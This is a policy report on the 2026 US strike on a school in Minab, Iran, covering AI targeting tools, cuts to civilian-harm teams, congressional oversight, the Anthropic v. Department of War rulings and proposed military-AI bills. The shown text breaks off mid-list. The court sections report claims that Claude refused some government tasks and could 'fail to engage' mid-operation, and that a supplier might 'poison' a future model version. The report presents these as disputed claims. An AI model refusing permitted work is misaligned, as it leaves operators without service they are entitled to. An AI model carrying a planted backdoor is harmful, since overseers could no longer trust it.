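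Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on March 11 that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". Commanders have also said that people made the final decisions about what to strike, and nothing in the reporting on Minab contradicts them. But when a person approves a target described as a naval facility, the approval does not show that anybody considered attacking a school.

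### The team that did not review the site

Teams assigned to reduce civilian harm might also have noticed the school. The Biden administration created them after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Their work included mapping where civilians lived and gathered, and suggesting less dangerous ways to strike. People who spoke to Bloomberg said that by 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced several of these teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in all. Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

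No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Investigators attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a separate decision not to involve the remaining staff in planning and operations. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine. It is unknown whether one would have saved the school. A team that mapped the area would have had a good chance of finding the school, which had its own website, but one person could not have mapped 1,000 sites.

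In a review dated May 13, 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, examined how the department had carried out its 2022 plan on civilian harm. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. It had also written new policies and opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and it was building a database of civilian harm that was due to start operating in October.

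That month, the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed major changes to the program. As of April 2026, Hegseth had not announced a decision on either proposal. Officials below him acted as if he had. They ended funding for the database, stopped holding meetings of the senior steering committee, and lost or reassigned many of the staff. An official at one regional or functional command said the command had largely given up this work by March 2025. An official at another did not want to spend money on a program that might soon change. Much of the program therefore disappeared through human choices alone, without a published decision that Congress could question.

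The program had weaknesses before the cuts. Fifteen parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not say until December 2024 which offices were responsible for the plan's actions. But the inspector general warned that the Pentagon might now be failing to follow the civilian casualty policy that federal law requires it to have. The under secretary for policy rejected the recommendation to make a plan for complying with the law, and the inspector general classified the recommendation as unresolved.

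Critics disagree about how far to trust this review. Just Security noted that the office began it on its own initiative in late 2024 but finished it after the previous inspector general was suddenly dismissed and amid doubts about his successor's independence. A former chief of harm assessments at the center called it a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026). The inspector general evaluated a plan and did not investigate Minab, so the review can explain why few people were available to check targets but not why nobody checked the one in Minab.

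### Who could be made to answer

The Pentagon has not publicly named anyone responsible for a decision that led to the strike. The table lists each reported decision with an assessment of which officeholder could be held accountable for it.

| Decision | Who made it, as far as is known | Who could be made to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the site classified as military | Unnamed intelligence staff, over about a decade | Heads of the agencies that maintain the database, before Congress |
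| Keeping the 2019 note outside the main database | Whoever designed and managed the two systems. The analyst did record the change | The same agency heads |
| Cutting the civilian-harm teams | Hegseth, according to Bloomberg's sources. The inspector general found no announced decision | Hegseth, the under secretary for policy and the Army secretary |
| Demanding a very large attack on the first day | The Trump administration | The president, through Congress and elections, and Hegseth |
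| Leaving the remaining civilian-harm staff out of planning | Not publicly known | Cooper, as head of the command |
| Expecting Maven to flag old data | Some Central Command staff | Their superiors. Palantir only if it had promised such a check |
| Putting the site on the first day's list | Central Command staff, using Maven's recommendations | Cooper and his targeting officers |
| Approving the strike | A commander whose name is not public | That commander, through military discipline or a court-martial |

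Every row has a corresponding office whose holder Congress could question. Congress is better placed here than in the cyber scenario, where nobody could have said which target the software would attack. Finding an individual to punish would be harder. The officer who approved the strike may have reasonably relied on a record that several others had reviewed, and the intelligence staff who neglected the record did not order anyone to fire.

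Under the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, Cooper would naturally be the one to answer for the strike, but the revision came only in April. He also ordered the investigation of his own command's attack. The Pentagon has since raised the inquiry to a higher level, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

### Four explanations

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that people, not AI, were to blame because analysts had missed changes in satellite images and failed to record a school that appeared in public sources. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought human error was more likely than a fault in new technology. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can examine far more information than analysts can, and that even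 a simple internet search would have found the school.

The strongest evidence for this account is that the record was already wrong when it reached Maven. A planner working from a paper list would have seen the same label. Nobody has suggested that the software mistook a picture of the school for a base, although Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts.

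The investigators who spoke to Bloomberg six months later did not dispute that the data were bad, but they said that some staff relied on Maven to catch old or inconsistent information and so were less likely to look for it themselves. Psychologists call this an omission error, a form of automation bias in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine gives no alert. The lack of a warning seems to have reassured staff at Central Command, whereas Holbrook's participants deferred to bad advice.

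The investigators also blamed haste and the staff cuts, which help to explain why nobody found the error in February. But extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to compare images, and a larger civilian-harm team only if planners had consulted it. Neither haste nor the cuts can explain why the record was wrong, since analysts had almost a decade of peace in which to correct it.

The explanations are therefore compatible. The United States would probably not have aimed at the building without the outdated record. The other three failures removed chances to catch the mistake.

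AI may also have contributed by making such a large first day of strikes possible. If the military could process only a tenth as many targets without Maven, the opening attack might have covered about 100 sites instead of 1,000, and Minab might not have been among them. This is speculative, because the Revolutionary Guard's navy was a priority and the base could have been on a shorter list too. But, as with Lavender, a faster system with the same error rate makes more mistakes.

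### What Congress has asked for and received

On March 12, within two weeks of the strike, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, Military Times reported. By then, the military had opened a formal investigation that was to include interviews with planners, commanders and the people who carried out the strike.

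Cooper testified in May that he was committed to transparency, but he called the investigation "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The location explains little of the delay, since the wall and the separate entrance had been visible from space for years. Cooper also dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no means to corroborate reported strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept pointed out that the Pentagon could have corroborated them with the database it had stopped funding.

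On July 13, more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, asked for the investigation's findings in unclassified form within a week, along with a plan to prevent another such strike. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. The same month, Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that he had left the department unable to comply with the law on civilian harm, according to The Intercept (2026). Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reported that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader in person, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm."

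President Trump continued to question whether the United States was involved. In June he said, "I don't think it was us", and in July he said nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Pentagon personnel had known within hours. CNN reported that the Pentagon had also delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

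Participants in the investigation said that by autumn it had been "all but complete" for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff they intended to hold the report until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon still officially described the investigation as ongoing. More than 70 Democrats sent Hegseth another letter on October 8. Mark Esper, a defense secretary in Trump's first term, said the government should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them.

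The report remained secret after the elections. On November 22, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, noted that the government had still not given the causes of the strike. By December 5, the Pentagon had withheld its findings for 40 weeks after the attack, although it had published a censored version of its *Vincennes* investigation within seven weeks of that incident.

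The military has finished its inquiry into another strike from the same weekend. On March 1, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait. In mid-November, the Army briefed at least three of the soldiers' families on a report of nearly 400 pages, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. That report is not public either, and some of the families were dissatisfied with it, but those briefed received an official account of how their relatives had died. There is no sign that the families in Minab have received one from the United States.

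Lawmakers have also found it hard to observe the war firsthand. On March 3, Hegseth ordered officials not to support congressional trips to Central Command's region without his personal approval. In October, the Pentagon refused to let Senators Chris Murphy, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, visit a damaged air base in Qatar, according to Minval Politika's *Пентагон засекретил ущерб от иранских ударов даже для Конгресса*. Central Command counted about 60 meetings, calls and other contacts with Congress during the year. Some Republican senators complained that the Pentagon had kept Democrats out of certain secret briefings.

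The letters had no legal force because Democrats, in the minority, could not issue subpoenas without Republican help. Few Republicans publicly joined them. One exception was Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who introduced a resolution in September to impeach Hegseth and cited the strike in its article on disregard for laws on civilian harm.

The House committee's version of the annual defense bill would require the Pentagon to give that committee the final Minab report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could postpone that deadline indefinitely by calling the investigation "ongoing." A fixed calendar date would be harder to avoid. The Senate's draft also seeks the release of the Minab report and other investigations of civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on the final text in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military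 Integration From NDAA*.

From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the report, the approving officer's file and Palantir's records. Executive Order 14438 could keep some of Palantir's communications from them. The Pentagon could also claim that parts of the report are privileged or classified. These disputes would be about access to documents that officials say already exist.

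### The United Nations finding

On September 17, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022, became the first official body to publish findings on the strike. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack on the school. It reached the same conclusion about the strike in Lamerd, which Central Command denies carrying out. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity.

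The experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and so ruled out a missile that had missed the base. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, summarized this as a finding that the United States had intentionally targeted a school building. That summary is accurate about the aim, but it could wrongly suggest the mission concluded that American officers knew children were inside. The mission found that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site and acted recklessly, which it considered worse than negligence.

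The mission said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not verified it adequately. But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an old classification and mentioned no commander. Both accounts could be true, since a report about a visiting commander might have moved an outdated entry up the target list. If so, somebody looked at this particular site shortly before the attack, which makes it harder to blame the error on the number of targets.

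The finding concerns the United States as a state, and an institution can have all the relevant information even when no individual in it does. But a prosecutor who charged one officer with recklessness would have to prove what that officer knew. The 2019 analyst knew about the changes but may not have known about the strike, and the commander who approved the strike may never have heard of the changes.

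The mission's conclusion is not legally binding, but courts could use its evidence later. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council as unserious, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither offered a different account of what happened in Minab.

### A sworn statement in a pollution case

The most specific official statement about AI in the Iran strikes is a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, filed in a lawsuit over air pollution. In April 2026, the NAACP sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that it had installed and run 27 gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the required permits. The turbines power data centers for xAI's Grok models. On June 15, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and attached Stanley's declaration to its request.

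*Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) reports that Stanley swore that "frontier workflows" in Maven had let American forces fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 different targets within 96 hours. He credited the increased efficiency to a government version of Grok. C4ISRNET (2026) reported that this version supports targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment inside Maven. It also reported that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens, or about 1.5 billion words, on the Pentagon's top-secret network each day.

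The declaration is valuable because it is sworn and comes from a named official, but it is vague. C4ISRNET noted that Stanley did not explain how operators had used Grok in combat. A "workflow" could mean choosing a target or summarizing a fuel report. Other models may have done some of the work, since press reports in March had described Claude as the model inside Maven. Stanley also had a reason to stress Grok's importance, because he was arguing that shutting down the turbines would damage national security.

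C4ISRNET reported that the 96 hours were the first four days of combat, which would include the attack on the school. House Democrats had asked in March whether Maven helped to identify that target. Three months later, the Pentagon told a court how many targets Maven had helped it to hit, in a case where the number supported its argument. In Kareem's lawsuit, officials had refused to say even whether one man was a target. The executive decides when such information is too secret to disclose, and once it has disclosed the part that helps its case, an opponent in court usually can't force it to disclose the rest.

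## Anthropic v. Department of War: courts review a contract dispute over autonomous weapons

On February 27, 2026, the day before American missiles hit the school in Minab, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, an AI model that partly powered Maven at the time. Claude's developer, Anthropic, had refused to let the military use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

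Anthropic challenged both designations. A judge in California struck down one in August as retaliation for the company's public criticism, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September. Military software suppliers are usually defendants claiming immunity from damages, but Anthropic was the plaintiff. The judges ruled on how the government had treated Anthropic, not on how the military may use AI to choose targets.

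### Two uses Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the negotiations. Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on largely undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Lin's order does not define "lethal autonomous warfare", so it is unclear how the ban applied to a weapon that picks its own targets while a person watches and can stop it.

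In the fall of 2025, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to other companies in a memorandum that required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

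Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them, and he set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by then, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. Trump posted his order the next day at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth followed with a post that barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

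### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth issued both formal designations on March 3. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | As part of the 2011 NDAA | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
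| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (August 27) | Designation upheld, 2–1 (September 25) |

Lin acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on March 26, which is a temporary order for a plaintiff who is likely to win. The injunction stopped the government from carrying out Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to replace Claude by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

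On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active military conflict. The United States and Iran had reached a ceasefire the day before the ruling. Three weeks later, Trump declared that the ceasefire had "terminated" hostilities. The administration therefore benefited in court from an active conflict whose existence it soon denied to Congress. The judges could not have known Trump would say this, and the fighting later resumed.

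MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explained that the two orders left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies. Defense contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it for other work.

### The August judgment in California

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth announced it. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin treated this as direct evidence that the government was punishing the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids.

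The government's other actions were hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth threatened to use a law that would have treated Claude as essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity.

Lin also found that the government had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no warning and no chance to respond. A response could have corrected the memorandum's errors about the technology. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once Anthropic delivers a model, it cannot access, alter or shut it down, and cannot see what military users ask it. To change the model, the company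 has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before using. The government's lawyers then stopped relying on the risk of interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

Section 3252 did not fit the facts either. Lin read it as covering covert acts by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress and its own regulations required. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth had to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but the six identical letters he sent left this out. Lin's order mentions no request from Congress for the missing explanation, and a duty to notify Congress does little to support oversight if committees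 accept incomplete notices.

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's main arguments, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also said the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so her permanent injunction does not require anyone to buy Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's judgment in September

At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). They formed the majority on September 25. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

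The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered what a supplier does to a product's function, not why. Anthropic manipulates Claude in this sense when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas as adding that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

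The government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the military's version of Claude after delivery. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the majority found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. The government's example in California was weak evidence about weapons because it involved the ordinary commercial version, which refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

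The other main evidence was a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Katsas concluded that officials could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

Judge Karen Henderson, who wrote the 2021 opinion against the journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, dissented. She thought Congress had meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

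Both readings have some support in the text. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary", which suggests the supplier need not be an enemy. But "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Every software company also decides what its product will and won't do, and if open design choices count as manipulation, almost any limit the Pentagon dislikes could become a supply-chain risk. Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), argues that the majority relied too much on a dictionary and that Congress's own statements describe a different kind of threat.

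The different wording of the two laws explains how one designation could fail and the other survive. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while Katsas held that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Lin required notice before the designation, while Katsas found it enough that the Pentagon notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision. The rulings differ partly because Lin was also reviewing Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, which the Pentagon's lawyers conceded had no legal authority.

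On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no legal question of broad importance, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

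The petition was still pending in late November, and the FASCSA restrictions remain in force. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, published after the September ruling, reports no further action in California since Lin's permanent injunction.

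### What the judges did not decide

Both courts examined the government's motives, the process it gave Anthropic, the meaning of a procurement law and the evidence in the Pentagon's file. They did not decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, whether a machine may lawfully select a human target, or what Claude had done in Venezuela or Iran.

The D.C. Circuit came closest to these subjects when Judge Katsas referred to the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*. He was deferring to Hegseth's prediction about one danger. A model without such limits could fail in the opposite way, by attacking when it should have refused, but the case did not require the judges to compare the two dangers.

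Anthropic still got much further than the plaintiffs in the kill-list cases. It won an injunction 17 days after filing, while Kareem litigated for almost four years without learning whether he was a target. Anthropic could easily show an injury, because Hegseth had announced the designation publicly and the company stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue. The government also filed its whole administrative record on the public docket. Judges could therefore review a defense secretary's wartime decision about military AI when a plaintiff had standing, a legal standard to invoke and access to the documents, all of which someone harmed by an AI-assisted strike would usually lack.

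### Should a supplier limit lawful force?

Despite their public dispute, Anthropic and the Pentagon agree on who makes military decisions. Amodei wrote on February 26 that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". They disagree over whether refusing to supply a product for a particular use amounts to making such a decision.

One argument for a supplier's limits is that Congress has not banned fully autonomous weapons, so a Pentagon promise to use Claude only lawfully would not rule them out. Directive 3000.09 permits them after senior review, and the executive branch can waive that review or rewrite the directive by itself. Some bills would write limits like Anthropic's into law. Until Congress passes one, a contract term may be the only restriction that officials cannot change alone.

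Developers also know their own models. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from an understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A manufacturer can likewise refuse to certify an engine above a certain altitude without taking over the air force's planning. This argument supports the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance, which rested largely on a judgment about what a democracy should do to its own citizens. The argument would also no longer apply if a later model were reliable enough.

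Hegseth objected that the commander in chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said much the same in April. Voters can remove a president who misuses force, but not a company's board. A company can also loosen its own rules at will, and Anthropic had agreed during these negotiations to drop most of its restrictions. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* similarly criticized the "constitution" that governs Claude's behavior because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and "can rewrite it tomorrow".

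The Pentagon worries that a supplier who disapproves of an operation might withhold service during it. There is little evidence for this. Anthropic had no means of switching Claude off, and the government conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model. The worry still has some basis, because developers do train models to refuse requests, and tests before deployment might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. A commander could reasonably decline to rely on such a model for missile defense. That is a good reason to buy a different model or test more thoroughly, but a weaker reason to forbid contractors to use Claude in any of their work for the Pentagon.

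Michael has also described Anthropic's limits as broader than the courts' accounts suggest. In November, he complained on CNBC that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState reported that Anthropic had allowed Claude to be used for weapons development, and Lin's order describes only two uses that the company still refused.

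A supplier's terms give it less power when the customer can go elsewhere, as the Pentagon could. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and by June the Pentagon's chief AI officer was crediting xAI's Grok with the speed of strikes on Iran. One company's refusal therefore restricts only one product, so it is a weak check on the military and falls well short of a veto. If all the leading developers adopted the same limits, the check would be much stronger, but so would the objection that private companies were setting defense policy.

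### One more decision-maker

When a supplier limits how the military may use its AI, the supplier becomes another participant in decisions about force. Whether that obscures responsibility depends on the form the limits take. Named people choose a fixed contract term and put it in writing at a known time, long before an attack. In this case, the emails, draft clauses and deadlines are an unusually clear record of who wanted which power and why.

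A right to approve individual uses would be much worse for oversight. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that officials would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy.

If such an arrangement existed, a ship's captain facing a swarm of drones might telephone an executive who had three minutes to answer and could not see the classified intelligence. If the executive refused to allow the weapon's use and sailors died, or approved it and the weapon sank a ferry, Congress would have to divide responsibility between the captain and a private citizen. Executive Order 14438 could also make it harder for Congress to get the company's records.

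Intermediaries complicate even fixed contract terms. Anthropic supplied Claude to the military largely through other companies' platforms, and those companies agreed to its usage policy. The dispute over the overseas operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive said something to another software vendor about Claude's use. The record does not show whether the executive's concern was technical, moral or legal. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, yet Michael cited the remark as a reason for the designation.

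The terms are also hard to enforce. Lin called the usage policy a purely contractual limit, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If the military had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon, the company might have learned of it only from a leak or a cooperative contractor.

The two limits did not cover most of the work that AI does in targeting. The military could still use Claude to summarize intelligence or point out sites for an officer to consider. It used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited by Freedom Bunker. A ban on fully autonomous weapons keeps a person at the last step before a strike, but in Minab a person did approve the target, relying on a record about ten years out of date. A contract term requiring the software to display the age of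 its intelligence would have addressed that danger more directly.

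## What Congress has enacted and proposed on military AI

Anthropic's contract terms limited only Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon could buy from another company. A statute would apply to every model the Pentagon used, and a defense secretary could not negotiate it away. Congress has enacted few such laws. Those in force mostly require reports on autonomous weapons, which would not have covered the strike on the school in Minab, because people carried out that attack on a target that software had recommended.

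In May and June 2026, senators introduced bills that go further, and the Armed Services Committees put parts of them into the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. Several would make the military keep records of how it chose a target. None had become law by December 5.

### The laws in force

The NDAA for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days after it changes Directive 3000.09. The 2025 NDAA also requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 NDAA requires notice when officials waive the directive.

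These duties help the committees track the policy but give them no say in it. A president could order an end to the directive's senior reviews and tell Congress a month later. The update Trump ordered in June 2026 was due by the end of September. If the Pentagon has issued it in secret, the committees should know even though the public does not. The yearly report also goes to the committees, so outsiders cannot easily check how many weapons it lists.

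The 2025 NDAA states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision sets no penalty for a president who automates a launch.

Congress has been firmer about whose AI the Pentagon may use. The 2026 NDAA restricts AI from certain foreign companies. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate committee's version of the 2027 NDAA, would add ten Chinese developers by name, including Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei.

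### What the 2026 bills would require

Just Security described the Senate bills as among the first serious attempts in Congress to set safeguards for military AI. The bills came seven years after the military used Maven in the operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. The bills' sponsors disagree about how to hold the military accountable.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require the Pentagon to identify a "designated commander" for each engagement, or class of engagements, by a weapon that uses AI to generate, rank, recommend or engage targets. That officer would be accountable regardless of how much the AI contributed. The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, which would make it harder to blame an operator.

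But one appointment could cover a whole class of strikes. The Pentagon might name Admiral Cooper for every Maven-assisted strike on Iran, and Congress would not learn who had looked at the school. Naming him would not make him guilty either, since a prosecutor would still have to meet the legal test for command responsibility.

A less prominent clause in Schiff's bill, which might have been more useful in Minab, would require the weapon's software to show operators, in real or near-real time, the quality and sufficiency of the data it relied on. A warning that nobody had checked a building's record for years would qualify.

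Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* relies more on records. The Pentagon would have to keep enough information about target selection, the system's logic and the operators' actions for someone to review a strike afterwards. The duty would cover any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons, so nobody would have to decide whether Maven is a weapon. However, the duty would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable".

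Kelly would also set up a central repository of incident reports, modeled on the aviation systems that collect reports of mistakes and near misses. The defense committees would receive a classified briefing on its findings at least twice a year. Another section would create an office under the defense secretary to oversee civilian-harm work in planning and targeting. That would address a gap, since no civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. But federal law already required a policy on civilian casualties when the Pentagon let much of its program lapse.

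According to Just Security's summary, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require the Pentagon to document high-consequence uses of AI so that auditors could examine them, and to notify Congress of certain high-consequence capabilities. The Pentagon could delay the notice if immediate disclosure would endanger national security. A person would also have to review uncertain or anomalous outputs. That rule might not have caught the error in Minab, because nothing in the public reporting suggests that the software treated the school's record as uncertain.

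A bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed would sort AI systems into tiers and require testing and certification. It would exempt some weapons that people continuously supervise, if the defense secretary considers them "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives. The secretary would have to notify Congress, which could object. An objection that never went to the president for signature would probably be invalid under the *Chadha* ruling on legislative vetoes.

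Senator Elissa Slotkin has proposed barring AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, from certain surveillance inside the United States, and from killing through autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The defense secretary could waive the last ban in "extraordinary circumstances", but only for a system whose error rate is no higher than that of trained operators. This standard is clearer than "appropriate", but the Pentagon would first have to measure how often its operators make mistakes. No human error rate was available for comparison with Lavender.

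In the House, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs have proposed requiring the military to confirm AI-generated targets with sources other than AI. This would guard against software that invents or misreads something, but it would protect less against an old human error. Intelligence staff wrote the file that labeled the school a military building, so a planner might have used it as the confirmation.

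### Senate sections 1647 and 1653

The Senate Armed Services Committee based its text mainly on the Coons-Reed bill and added large parts of Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the text. Madeline Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) interprets both chambers' versions as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. This is only partly true of the AI provisions, because section 1647 also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

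Section 1647 would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law and extend it to some targeting software. It covers lethal autonomous weapons and AI that helps to validate or acquire a target, calculate how to strike it or decide whether to engage it. As far as practicable, these systems would have to keep records of target data, the system's logic and operators' actions, and let people supervise and stop them. Operators would train to work without the system and could report doubts about it without fear of reprisal. An incident repository like Kelly's would collect failures and near misses, but the committee replaced his twice-yearly briefings with a yearly report on how the Pentagon was administering the section.

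The Arms Control Association describes this as codifying the existing review process. The details differ, though, and several of the differences would weaken it:

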